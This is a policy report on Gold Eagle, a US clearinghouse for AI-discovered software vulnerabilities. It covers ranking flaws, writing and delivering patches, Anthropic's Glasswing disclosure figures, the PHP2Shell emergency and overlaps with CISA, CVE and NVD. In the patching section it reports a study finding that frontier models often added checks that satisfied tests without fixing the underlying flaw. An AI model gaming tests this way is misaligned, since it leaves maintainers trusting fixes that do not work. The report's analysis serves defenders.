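A newly found flaw under embargo has no EPSS score, because EPSS covers only published CVEs. It isn't in the KEV catalog either, even if a spy agency has been using it for a year. A published flaw that attackers have ignored for five years is probably a low risk, but the lack of a score or KEV entry for an unpublished flaw doesn't indicate how risky it is.

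A validator with a working proof of concept can usually still calculate a CVSS base score for a new flaw and judge whether attackers could automate the exploit and how much control they would gain. So the clearinghouse can know fairly well how much damage the flaw could do, but it has little direct evidence of how likely an attack is.

The clearinghouse could use indirect evidence to judge how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. If four people report the same flaw in one week, attackers with similar AI tools may find it soon too. Software that merges duplicate reports could count them with no extra work, although people scan popular programs more, so the count partly reflects popularity. Analysts could also consider how much effort the proof of concept took, since an exploit that a model wrote in ten minutes is unlikely to be difficult for criminals. Another indicator is whether attackers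 have repeatedly exploited earlier flaws in the same product.

The ranking should change when the patch comes out, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Suppose a flaw in a widely used web server is so obscure that only one researcher has found it. The maintainer might reasonably patch flaws that are easier to find first. Once the patch for the obscure flaw is published, though, that flaw could go to the top of every operator's list. A clearinghouse therefore has to rank most flaws at least twice, first for the people who write the patch and then for the people who install it.

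Methods that rank flaws one at a time can also miss combinations. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the CVE forum that a weakness can become more serious when an attacker combines it with another. One flaw might give an attacker limited control of an office computer, while another gives total control of a server that only office computers can reach. Each may look moderate on its own, but together they let an outsider take over the server. Gold Eagle could be well placed to notice such pairs because it may hold reports about both products before either flaw is public.

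### Three invented flaws at a bank, a hospital and an agency

Suppose vendors have just released patches for three flaws: flaw A in a file-transfer program, flaw B in a document viewer, and flaw C in an archive for scanned images. A bank, a hospital and a federal agency use all three products. The three shared answers are the same for each organization, but exposure differs. The table applies the directive's deadlines to all three organizations, although only the agency has to follow them.

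| | Flaw A: file transfer | Flaw B: document viewer | Flaw C: image archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the KEV catalog | No | Yes | No |
| Automatable | Yes | No | No |
| Technical impact | Total | Partial | Total |
| Bank | Exposed: 3 days | Not exposed: 14 days | Not exposed: next upgrade |
| Hospital | Not exposed: 60 days | Not exposed: 14 days | Exposed: 14 days |
| Federal agency | Not exposed: 60 days | Not exposed: 14 days | Not exposed: next upgrade |

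The bank's customers upload documents through the file-transfer program, so anyone on the internet can reach it. The bank should fix A first, then B, then C.

At the hospital, only staff can reach the file-transfer program, but outside doctors log in to the image archive over the internet to view X-rays. B and C therefore share a 14-day deadline, and the directive doesn't break the tie. The hospital decides to fix C first, then B, then A. Attackers are already using B, which is a good reason to start with it, but C could give an attacker total control of images that surgeons need in an emergency. SSVC's mission question would bring that need into the ranking, but the directive leaves it out.

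The agency uses all three products internally. It ranks B first, then A, then C, because only B has a record of exploitation and A is easier to automate than C.

The three organizations therefore rank the flaws in three different orders, even though only one of the directive's criteria varies between them. If a clearinghouse ranked the flaws by their worst-case deadlines, A would come first for everyone. That would suit the bank, but the hospital would spend its next maintenance day on a program that outsiders can't reach while its X-ray archive remained open to attack.

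A still matters, however, because an attacker who gets into an office computer through B might then reach the file-transfer program. Carpenter thinks attackers are far less likely to use flaws this way than to attack public-facing systems directly, which supports the longer deadline. But if the hospital can't fix B quickly, it has good reason to deal with A sooner than the table suggests.

### Who should decide the order?

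Katie Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, argues that prioritization stays with individual organizations because they have the business context. She says a central body can't produce one ranking of fixes that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She considers two, possibly three, of the directive's four criteria subjective and specific to each organization.

Her count is debatable. CERT/CC's guide treats only exposure as a fact about the operator's own machine and treats the other three criteria as facts about the flaw. KEV status is the same for everyone, but automation and impact may depend on local defenses, such as a firewall that blocks the usual route of attack or a setting that limits what the software can do. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the count, because even one local criterion produced three different orders in the invented example.

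The best reply is that the government knows things that operators don't. Intelligence agencies follow hostile states, and the FBI investigates criminal groups, so officials may learn that attackers are preparing to target hospitals before any hospital notices. Carney told the forum that good prioritization requires information about attackers and their campaigns as well as about an organization's own exposure. A small hospital has little chance of collecting the information about attackers itself. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that local governments and other small operators may lack the resources to identify and respond to new vulnerabilities on their own.

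This is a better argument for central warnings than for a central list. An intelligence agency may know that criminals are interested in hospitals, but it is unlikely to know which hospitals have an image archive on the open internet. Some of what it knows will also be secret, so it may have to call a flaw urgent without explaining why. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt said in Infosecurity Magazine that defenders need to see how the models rank severity, and that people who understand the business still have to decide what gets fixed first. An unexplained rank makes that decision harder, because operators can't tell whether the reason for it applies to their own systems.

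Krell doubts that better ranking will help much. He said Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck" because security teams already had more repairs than they could complete. The low repair rate for KEV flaws supports his view. But limited capacity is also a reason to rank well, because the order determines which flaws stay open when a team can't fix everything. The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August thought the government's promises were overblown but accepted that Gold Eagle could help organizations prioritize.

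### Combining a central and a local ranking

Under the directive, CISA supplies information about the flaw, and each agency adds information about its own machines. Gold Eagle could divide the work the same way with private operators by publishing assessments of each flaw's exploitation, automation and impact, with supporting evidence and any sector-specific warnings. Each operator's software could then factor in the exposure and importance of its own machines to rank what to fix first. Carney suggested that connecting such data might be a more valuable use of AI than finding more vulnerabilities.

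Suppose Gold Eagle learned that a criminal group was preparing to attack hospitals through flaw C. It could warn hospitals and advise them to treat C as if it were in the KEV catalog. C would then meet three criteria at the hospital, which would have three days to fix it instead of 14 and would also need to do a forensic check. The hospital would no longer have to guess whether to fix B or C first. The bank and the agency could keep fixing flaws in their existing order, because the warning wouldn't apply to them.

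Local information could also improve the order in which maintainers write patches. Suppose Gold Eagle had asked operators beforehand which products they expose to the internet, and 400 had named the file-transfer program but only 50 the image archive. If one team had to write patches for both, it would do better to start with the file-transfer program, unless there was a specific threat to the 50 operators exposing the image archive. Asking about products in advance would be much safer than asking who was exposed to a particular secret flaw, which would reveal where to look for it. But an attacker could use the answers as a list of targets, and some operators might reasonably refuse to give them.

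## Getting fixes written and delivered to operators

Even after a vulnerability is ranked highly, someone still has to write and test a patch, find the products that contain the faulty code, warn the operators who use them, and get the patch onto their machines. Trump's order makes Gold Eagle responsible for coordinating this work. Officials have promised more than coordination but have explained little about how that would happen.

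### Writing and testing the patch

A vendor or maintainer has to know about a flaw before fixing it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, so a vendor would presumably get the usual email about a new case.

An engineer then finds and corrects the mistake that caused the fault. Tests should show that the proof of concept no longer works, that close variations on it also fail, and that the software otherwise behaves as before. Each older version that customers still use may need an adapted patch and further tests.

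AI can draft patches as well as find flaws. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic sends a draft patch with its report when its tools can produce one, labels the draft's origin, and offers to help the maintainer finish it. Maintainers have good reason to check these drafts carefully. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities under varying instructions. To pass, a patch had to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing the software's behavior, and few did. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

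That result looks much worse than the one at Capital One, where about 80% of the AI-generated fixes Chris Nims described needed no changes. But the researchers chose hard cases, and developers have since released stronger models. AI may already be good enough to draft most routine patches but still need close supervision on the flaws that matter most to a national clearinghouse.

In July a senior White House official told reporters that a "team of industry and government engineers" would fix vulnerabilities "in a way that mitigates risk for industry absorbing them", The Record reported. This may be the program's most valuable promise, because it would add people who can repair code. But officials haven't explained whether the engineers would write patches, review other people's, or only give advice. The engineers would also need cooperation from open-source maintainers, who have to accept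 a patch before it enters the official code, and from commercial vendors, whose source code outsiders usually can't see without permission.

The team could probably help open-source projects most. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that participating experts could help developers understand and fix flaws in their code. It also pointed out that users sometimes write their own patches for versions a project no longer supports, and that the clearinghouse could tell others about these patches.

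### Tracing the products that contain the code

Patching a library doesn't fix the products that contain it. Suppose one vendor builds a library into a report generator, and another builds the report generator into a hospital records system. The library's maintainer publishes a patch on 1 March. The first vendor needs two weeks to update the report generator, and the second needs three more to update the records system. The hospital gets its fix on 5 April, and for those five weeks attackers can study the library's patch to find the flaw.

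Coordinators try to avoid this by having all affected vendors publish together, but they first have to know which vendors are affected. They can find out with a simple search if each product has a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components. Few vendors had these lists when the Log4j flaw appeared. Even a complete list shows only that a product contains the library, so the vendor still has to check whether the product uses the faulty part.

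Katie Moussouris's hope that a clearinghouse could route fixes to everyone affected depends on this tracing. Officials have said less about this step than about any other. A central body could reuse the results, since a list of the products that contain a flawed library would be just as useful when someone finds another flaw in that library.

### Warning operators without leaking the flaw

At the July launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still creating a system to distribute findings without leaks. No one seems to have publicly announced that it is finished. The system may simply be VINCE, or its successor VINCE-NT, which opened in September with secure file sharing. But those platforms mainly connect reporters, coordinators and vendors, so a hospital would normally learn of a flaw from the public note, at the same time as attackers.

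Telling operators earlier gives them time to prepare, but no distribution system can remove the risk of a leak. If each person who knows about a flaw independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it before the patch is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 9% when 90 people know (1 − 0.999^90) and about 59% when 900 know (1 − 0.999^900). A warning to every hospital in the country would almost certainly leak.

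Security teams therefore label what they share. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, "red" information is only for the people in the conversation, while "clear" information can be shared with anyone. WaterISAC marked its notice about Gold Eagle's launch as clear. These labels rely on trust, because a recipient can still forward a red message.

The clearinghouse could also send operators a mitigation, such as blocking outside logins to a product until further notice, without describing the flaw. This reveals less, though a skilled attacker would still learn which product to examine. It seems most worthwhile once attacks have started, because secrecy then protects much less.

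### What a usable warning contains

The White House promised "prioritized and actionable" information. An actionable warning must give a technician enough information to decide what to do without extensive research. The table shows what such a warning might look like for the image archive in the earlier invented example. The version numbers are also invented.

| What the operator needs | Example |
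|---|---|
| Affected versions | Versions 4.0 to 4.6 have the flaw |
| How to tell whether you are exposed | Find the version on the "About" page, then check whether anyone can log in from outside your network |
| The fix | Install version 4.7 from the vendor's customer site and allow 20 minutes for a restart |
| Mitigation if you can't install the fix | Block outside logins, or require doctors to connect through the hospital's private network first |
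| Deadline | 14 days if outsiders can reach the archive, otherwise the next upgrade |
| How to confirm the fix | The "About" page shows 4.7 after the restart |

Vendors' notices usually cover the fix. The exposure check is just as important, because it lets most recipients stop reading. The deadline has to depend on exposure for the same reason that one central ranking doesn't suit everyone. The restart time, which is easy to leave out, may determine whether the hospital can install the patch tonight or must wait for a maintenance day.

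### How far fixing lags behind finding

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to AI-found flaws. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source software and tracks the results on a dashboard of totals and in a ledger with one entry per finding.

Moussouris wrote for Luta Security in July that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs, or about 6%. Those numbers were about eight weeks old. They match the 22 May dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. Calling all the bugs "valid" was also too generous, because Anthropic (2026) had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports straight to maintainers who asked for them, with a warning that they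 might include false positives.

By November the gap looked even worse in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The security firm found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, out of 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, added that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. (The article gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the ledger's unique, active entries. They are 92% of those entries, and 13% of all 37,966 findings.)

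However, the dashboard for the same date shows 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The ledger's status probably lags because the ledger keeps a finding's details secret until its disclosure window closes. If so, roughly 400 of the 4,866 flaws already had patches.

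| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The choice of count makes a big difference to the trend. VulnCheck emphasized that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard total rose by 208. (The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.)

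The 37,966 findings are also a poor denominator. Anthropic (2026) calls them candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 of these as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to report many of the others. This delay can make reports redundant. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that were already patched when Anthropic reported them.

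By 2 November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, and 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%, had patches. That share had doubled since May, but the number of reports without a patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. On average, maintainers received about 150 reports and released about 23 patches a week.

These totals aren't perfectly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November count covers more AI models than the May count, and Anthropic had begun removing duplicates. Many reports were also too recent for anyone to have patched the flaw. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had skipped outside review, so some of those needed no patch. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws in the 1,862 reviewed reports, two thirds of the reviewed flaws would still be unpatched.

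Daniel Stenberg's experience at curl shows that a maintainer can do a lot of work and release few patches. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports. By early November, Stenberg had examined 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but low in severity, according to Poireault. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because there are so many of them.

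Checking findings before sending them would reduce this burden, but Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its new service lets maintainers request scans, but they have to sort the results themselves. Gold Eagle could help a great deal if its validation works, though it would also increase the number of confirmed flaws waiting for a patch.

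Large vendors are coping better. The ledger excludes vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Paid engineers can evidently work faster when their employer makes patching a priority, which volunteers often can't do.

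All these counts stop when the patch comes out. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Patches came seven days after exploits in Mandiant's average, but that average can only cover flaws that have an exploit, and most don't. It can also hide large differences in timing between flaws. If attackers exploited nine flaws one day after their patches came out and a tenth 79 days before its patch, the average would be seven days before the patch, even though operators had a day to install nine of the ten patches.

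Attackers can try to exploit a flaw before its public advisory or soon after its patch. The chief executive of the hosting company KnownHost said the company had seen attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing websites, about 64 days before the public advisory on 28 April 2026, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). In July, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, roughly 90 minutes after its developers released an emergency patch. Most administrators hadn't yet read the advisory, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

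Before a patch existed, cPanel's users needed someone to notice the attacks and recommend a mitigation, which a clearinghouse with information from many operators might do sooner. A faster delivery system would not have helped them at that stage. For WordPress, delivery was the main problem, but 90 minutes is too short to rely on a person reading a warning and scheduling the work. Only automatic updates or a mitigation already in place could reliably help.

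### Why operators patch slowly

In 2025, operators typically took 43 days to fully fix a KEV flaw. Some of that delay was due to carelessness, but operators also have good reasons to be slow.

A patch can break the system it protects. An untested update to a hospital's image archive might leave surgeons without X-rays, so the hospital tests it on a spare machine and waits for a maintenance window to install it. Some industrial equipment is harder to patch because it rarely stops. A water plant may shut down its pumps and their controllers only for planned maintenance, perhaps once a year. Cybersecurity Dive notes that operators may be unable to patch bespoke industrial systems at all and need other ways to reduce the risk. They can isolate the equipment, limit who connects to it, and watch its traffic for signs of an attack. Claroty, which sells security products for such equipment, thinks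 Gold Eagle's coordination could help these operators.

If the vendor has closed or stopped updating an old model, the operator can isolate the machine or replace it. Replacing a working medical scanner because of its software may cost far more than a small hospital can afford.

Operators are also short of staff. At a small utility, the person who installs patches may have to fix printers and reset passwords too. Justin Beals of the compliance company Strike Graph told Infosecurity Magazine that critical infrastructure lacks both the capacity to fix flaws and "clear ownership of who patches what by when".

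Section 2(c)(iii) of Trump's order is meant to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and other guidance for this. Access could be very useful, depending on the tool. Software that lists a hospital's products, matches them to warnings and tests patches would save its technician time, but a scanner that finds 500 more flaws would add to the technician's work.

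The provision doesn't guarantee small operators money or staff. Section 2(e) directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money, but only for applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities. Grants that could also pay for repairs would have been more useful to a rural hospital.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes after two flaws leaked before a patch was ready. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in the code for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several concerning bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and the project left them unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem. Earlier in 2026, researchers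 at Calif used AI to help build working exploits and told the PHP Foundation privately.

The sequence in October was:

- **17 October:** The first known attempt at exploitation took place, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches came out, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported.
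- **20 October:** Decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).
- **21 October:** PHP released patches for four version lines. Arghire reported mass activity by attackers soon afterwards, and found that many servers ran outdated versions.
- **23 October:** PHP warned of another flaw, which affected only unusual configurations. It recommended switching off a feature instead of issuing an emergency patch, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026).
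- **29 October:** This was CISA's deadline for civilian agencies to install the patches.

The information leaked before the patches came out, but the attempt on 17 October doesn't prove that the leak had started by then, because an attacker could have found the flaws independently.

InfoQ reported that on the day of the release, operators were trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package, and how to tell that the fix was in place. A usable warning answers these questions, among others.

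By late October, researchers had confirmed exploitation but seen no mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker judged that the industry had largely averted a wave of website hacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. It's hard to tell, because a low number of attacks could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the rush to patch worked.

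There appears to be no public report that Gold Eagle played any part. CISA's deadline for agencies rests on separate powers. Gold Eagle may have helped confidentially, but a flaw in software that runs most of the web is the sort of case for which Dan Lorenc thought people would want national coordination. If the clearinghouse did contribute, it could easily have shown its value by saying so afterwards.

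The more useful lesson may come from the two years before the emergency. The maintainers' 2024 decision not to fix the bugs was reasonable if nobody could exploit them, but AI later made that possible. A clearinghouse could keep a list of real flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and test them again whenever a much stronger model comes out.

### Does it matter that Gold Eagle can't compel a fix?

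Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. Beals agreed that better guidance alone doesn't lead to more repairs when defenders already have a backlog.

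They are right about engineers and maintenance windows, but a power to compel wouldn't create those either. Krell himself noted that federal agencies miss the mandatory deadlines in the KEV catalog. Ordering an unpaid maintainer to write a patch by Friday would be unfair and might make them quit. Compulsion makes more sense for a profitable vendor that assigns its engineers to new features instead of fixes, or for a large operator whose managers keep postponing maintenance.

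Better information can also help operators install more patches when research takes up much of their time. Suppose a utility's only technician has 40 hours a month for security and receives 20 warnings, five of which apply to the utility. If the warnings are vague, she needs three hours to work out whether each one applies and another five to test and install a patch. She has to check four warnings, on average, to find one that applies, so each installed patch takes 17 hours and she installs two a month. If the warnings are as clear as the one in the table, she can check each in 15 minutes. Checking all 20 takes five hours and installing the five patches takes 25, which leaves her ten hours.

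Because of such savings, the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were most positive about Gold Eagle's potential to raise awareness of patches. Lorenc said telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". But the savings disappear if the technician can shut down her equipment only once a year. A clear warning would then help her choose a mitigation, but the flaw would remain until the shutdown.

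For vendors and maintainers, money probably matters more than information. Moussouris wants governments to consider making commercial vendors legally liable for their software, to fund open-source maintainers, and to require companies to spend a share of their closed-source profits on the open-source libraries they use. These measures would go well beyond Gold Eagle's existing powers, but they would address the shortage of people to write patches.

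## How Gold Eagle fits with existing federal vulnerability programs

Federal programs were collecting vulnerability reports, numbering and describing the vulnerabilities, and warning operators years before Trump signed the order. The White House announcement did not name any of these programs, and SC Media pointed out the next day that the administration had not explained how the clearinghouse would interact with CISA's existing work. CISA has since explained how the clearinghouse relates to the agency's own disclosure program, but most of the other programs still appear to have no public explanation of how they relate to it.

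| Program | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | Reports of flaws, especially AI findings in bulk | Checked, merged and ranked findings, with information about fixes | No |
| CISA's CVD program | CISA, with Idaho National Laboratory | Reports of flaws in products | A patch or mitigation from the vendor, and a public advisory | No |
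| CVE Program | MITRE, a nonprofit, under CISA's oversight | Flaws that need a number | A public identifier and a short record | Only the organizations that issue numbers, which must follow its rules |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | CVE records | Severity scores and product lists for some records | No |
| Agency disclosure platform | CISA and its contractors | Reports of flaws in civilian agencies' own internet systems | A report that the agency must handle | Yes, civilian agencies, through Directive 20-01 |
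| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA | Information about attackers, from companies and agencies | Shared plans and warnings | No |
| Sector information-sharing centers | Industry groups | Government notices and members' own reports | Warnings for one industry | No |

Only one of the seven programs can require anything of the owners of vulnerable systems, and it covers only civilian federal agencies. That reflects a general limit on CISA's powers, which also applies to Gold Eagle. CISA's Chris Butera said in June, as AFCEA reported, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch."

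### CISA's disclosure program

The CVD program is the one that most resembles Gold Eagle. CISA divides the work into five steps. In May 2026 Kendall Bean, who leads the Idaho laboratory's disclosure team, described what happens along the way in slides published by the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group for electric-vehicle charging:

1. Collection. An analyst gathers reports, checks that each finding is new, and opens a case.
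2. Analysis. The vendor checks the researcher's claim. If necessary, CISA's V&V Lab assesses how much damage the flaw could do.
3. Coordination of the fix. The team encourages the vendor to write a patch and mediates between the vendor's development schedule and the researcher's deadline. If a patch is impossible, the team prepares a mitigation, preferably on the vendor's advice.
4. Application of the fix. The researcher tests the patch or mitigation where possible, and the publication date allows time for customers to install it.
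5. Disclosure. The researcher and the vendor review a draft advisory, CISA publishes it on its website, and the team submits a CVE record. The flaw may have received its CVE number at any earlier point.

The legal basis for the existing programs is section 659 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which places a national cybersecurity center inside CISA. The center's functions "shall include" detecting, identifying and receiving information about vulnerabilities that relate to critical infrastructure. However, the section provides only that the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" adopt policies for coordinating disclosures, so a secretary could probably end the coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) program without asking Congress. Gold Eagle is even less secure because it is based on an executive order, which any president can revoke.

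Section 659 also lets CISA subpoena the information it needs to identify and warn the owner of a vulnerable system, such as an industrial controller that CISA can see on the open internet but can't trace to a utility. A subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and the power does not extend to home computers or other personal devices. Gold Eagle could benefit if CISA used subpoenas to find the operators most at risk from a newly reported flaw, but officials have not publicly linked the subpoena power to Gold Eagle.

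CISA presents Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE and the CVD program, not a replacement for either. By that account, it mainly supplies findings for the CVD program's first step. Jamison reported that qualifying findings then become VINCE cases. These should go through the remaining steps like any other report. CISA's disclosure team took over the platform in September, so the same team can handle cases from both individual researchers and the bulk channel.

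Gold Eagle and CISA overlap in checking vulnerabilities, because Gold Eagle's software does some version of the first two steps before CISA opens a case. This saves analysts time if they trust the results, but only adds a stage if they repeat every check.

On 15 July, the day after the White House announced Gold Eagle, CISA and its four partners published a guide for suppliers on running a vulnerability disclosure program. The summary from the NSA (2026) does not mention the clearinghouse. The guide recommends that suppliers publish a disclosure policy, accept reports from everyone, and allow security testing across a broad range of their products. It also explains how intermediaries, such as third-party coordinators and national response teams, can supplement a supplier's program or stand in for one. Gold Eagle could be such an intermediary, but if suppliers follow the guide, more finders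 will have good reason to report to them directly, and fewer reports will need a federal channel.

### The two public catalogs

CVE and the NVD exist to make flaws public, but Gold Eagle receives many flaws that only a small group should know about yet. SC Media's description of Gold Eagle as joining "other federal vulnerability databases" such as CVE and the NVD is therefore a bit misleading.

According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the CVE Program divides its work among more than 530 organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Microsoft and GitHub are among the largest. CISA oversees the program and also acts as a "root", meaning it recruits and supervises some of the other authorities. The NVD then adds details to CVE records, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which NIST calls enrichment.

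Neither program has announced a formal relationship with Gold Eagle, and the White House announcement did not include NIST among the agencies involved. The programs will probably connect through CVE records, since a Gold Eagle finding that becomes a CISA case will normally receive one, which then enters the NVD. Nobody has explained whether Gold Eagle will also pass on other information, such as its ranking or the evidence from validation. If it doesn't, NIST's analysts might have to work out the severity of a flaw that another part of the government had already assessed.

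AI developers may soon need the clearinghouse less for getting CVE identifiers. The CVE Program has temporarily made OpenAI and Anthropic numbering authorities, so they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response and coordination at CISA, called this "a really big change" and said the program was testing the arrangement to learn as much as possible.

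### Flaws in agencies' own websites

A separate program covers flaws in the government's own systems. In September 2020, Directive 20-01 gave civilian agencies 180 days to publish a policy on which systems outsiders may test and how to report a flaw. According to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*, the directive also sets time limits for acknowledging and dealing with each report. CISA then offered agencies a shared platform, with the crowdsourcing company Bugcrowd and the contractor Endyna. The program pays no rewards, but it promises researchers a response.

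This platform remains separate from VINCE-NT, as French reported in September. The division makes sense because a flaw in a commercial product may affect thousands of customers, so it needs an embargo, a patch and a public advisory. The owner of an agency website can usually repair a flaw there without telling anyone else.

An AI scan of a federal website, though, may find both a mistake in the agency's own code, which belongs on the agency platform, and a flaw in the underlying commercial software, which belongs in VINCE-NT. No published rule covers a mixed batch that arrives at Gold Eagle. Someone would have to separate the findings, and the agency would presumably want to hear about its own mistake immediately, without waiting for the longer process for the commercial product to finish.

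### Groups that share warnings

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 so that security companies, cloud providers and agencies could plan for and respond to attacks together. It focuses more on attackers and their campaigns than on fixing individual products. For example, a member might report that a criminal group has started targeting hospitals, so that the others can look for signs of the group on their own networks.

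The collaborative already provides threat information similar to what the White House promised from Gold Eagle. Officials have not said whether the collaborative will supply Gold Eagle with information about attackers, distribute Gold Eagle's warnings, or have no role. Using the collaborative's members would be an obvious way to reach large technology companies quickly.

Sector information-sharing centers do similar work within one industry. WaterISAC serves water utilities, and banks and hospitals have equivalents. These centers are private, but section 659 includes them in the membership of CISA's center. *CISA Announces CVE “Vulnrichment” Program to Fill CVE Enrichment Gap* (Snow, 2024) is an ordinary WaterISAC notice to members about a new source of federal vulnerability data. Small utilities are unlikely to follow CISA's announcements closely, so it helps that WaterISAC picks out the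 relevant ones.

WaterISAC plans to pass on useful information from Gold Eagle, which is the clearest published link between the clearinghouse and a sector center. These centers may be Gold Eagle's best route to small operators, who already know them. But operators that don't belong to a center would need another source.

Reports of attacks still go through the existing incident channels, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises. Section 659 likewise treats receiving information about vulnerabilities and receiving reports of major incidents and ransom payments as separate functions. A hospital that discovers an intruder may therefore have to report the break-in and the flaw separately. The break-in report is far more urgent, because responders can help remove the intruder before any patch exists.

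### How AI volume is changing the older programs

#### NIST analyzes fewer flaws

On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up its goal of enriching every CVE record. NIST (2026) attributed the change to rising submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

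The new priorities include flaws in the KEV catalog and in what NIST defines as critical software. The NVD still lists all other flaws, but marks them "Lowest Priority" and schedules no immediate analysis. Users can ask for a particular record by email. NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The security executive Caitlin Condon told The Hacker News (2026) that this was no great surprise, because NIST had already signaled a move to risk-based priorities.

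NIST seems to have had little choice, because even if it matched its record 2025 output this year, it would cover fewer than half of the more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November. In August it asked for public comments on modernizing its vulnerability database, due by 13 October.

Under the same decision, NIST no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a flaw that the numbering authority has already scored. Many numbering authorities are vendors, so the only routine score often comes from the company that made the mistake.

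On 30 June, Citrix disclosed a flaw in its NetScaler networking products that it said could cause unpredictable behavior and denial of service, meaning that attackers could disrupt the system. On 14 August, the security company watchTowr showed that attackers could also run their own code on the machine without logging in, which is much worse. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 26 August with a three-day deadline for agencies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, argues that anyone who relied on Citrix's description would have ranked the flaw too low for about eight weeks. NIST might also have missed the error, since it would have started from the same description. A clearinghouse that tested a proof of concept before publication would have had a better chance of catching it.

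#### Can the CVE system scale?

CVE's leaders were more optimistic about their program. Cerkovnik told the Black Hat conference in August that it "will find a way to scale" and was now financially sound. She had reason to be reassuring, because CISA's contract with MITRE had nearly expired in April 2025, leading some experts to question whether the US government should be in charge of the system.

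Other people close to the program were less confident. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said that vulnerabilities now arrive "at an AI pace" while people still process them "at a human scale". Katie Noble, who handles product security at Intel and sits on the CVE board, said at DEF CON that the program was not designed for this influx. "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point," she said.

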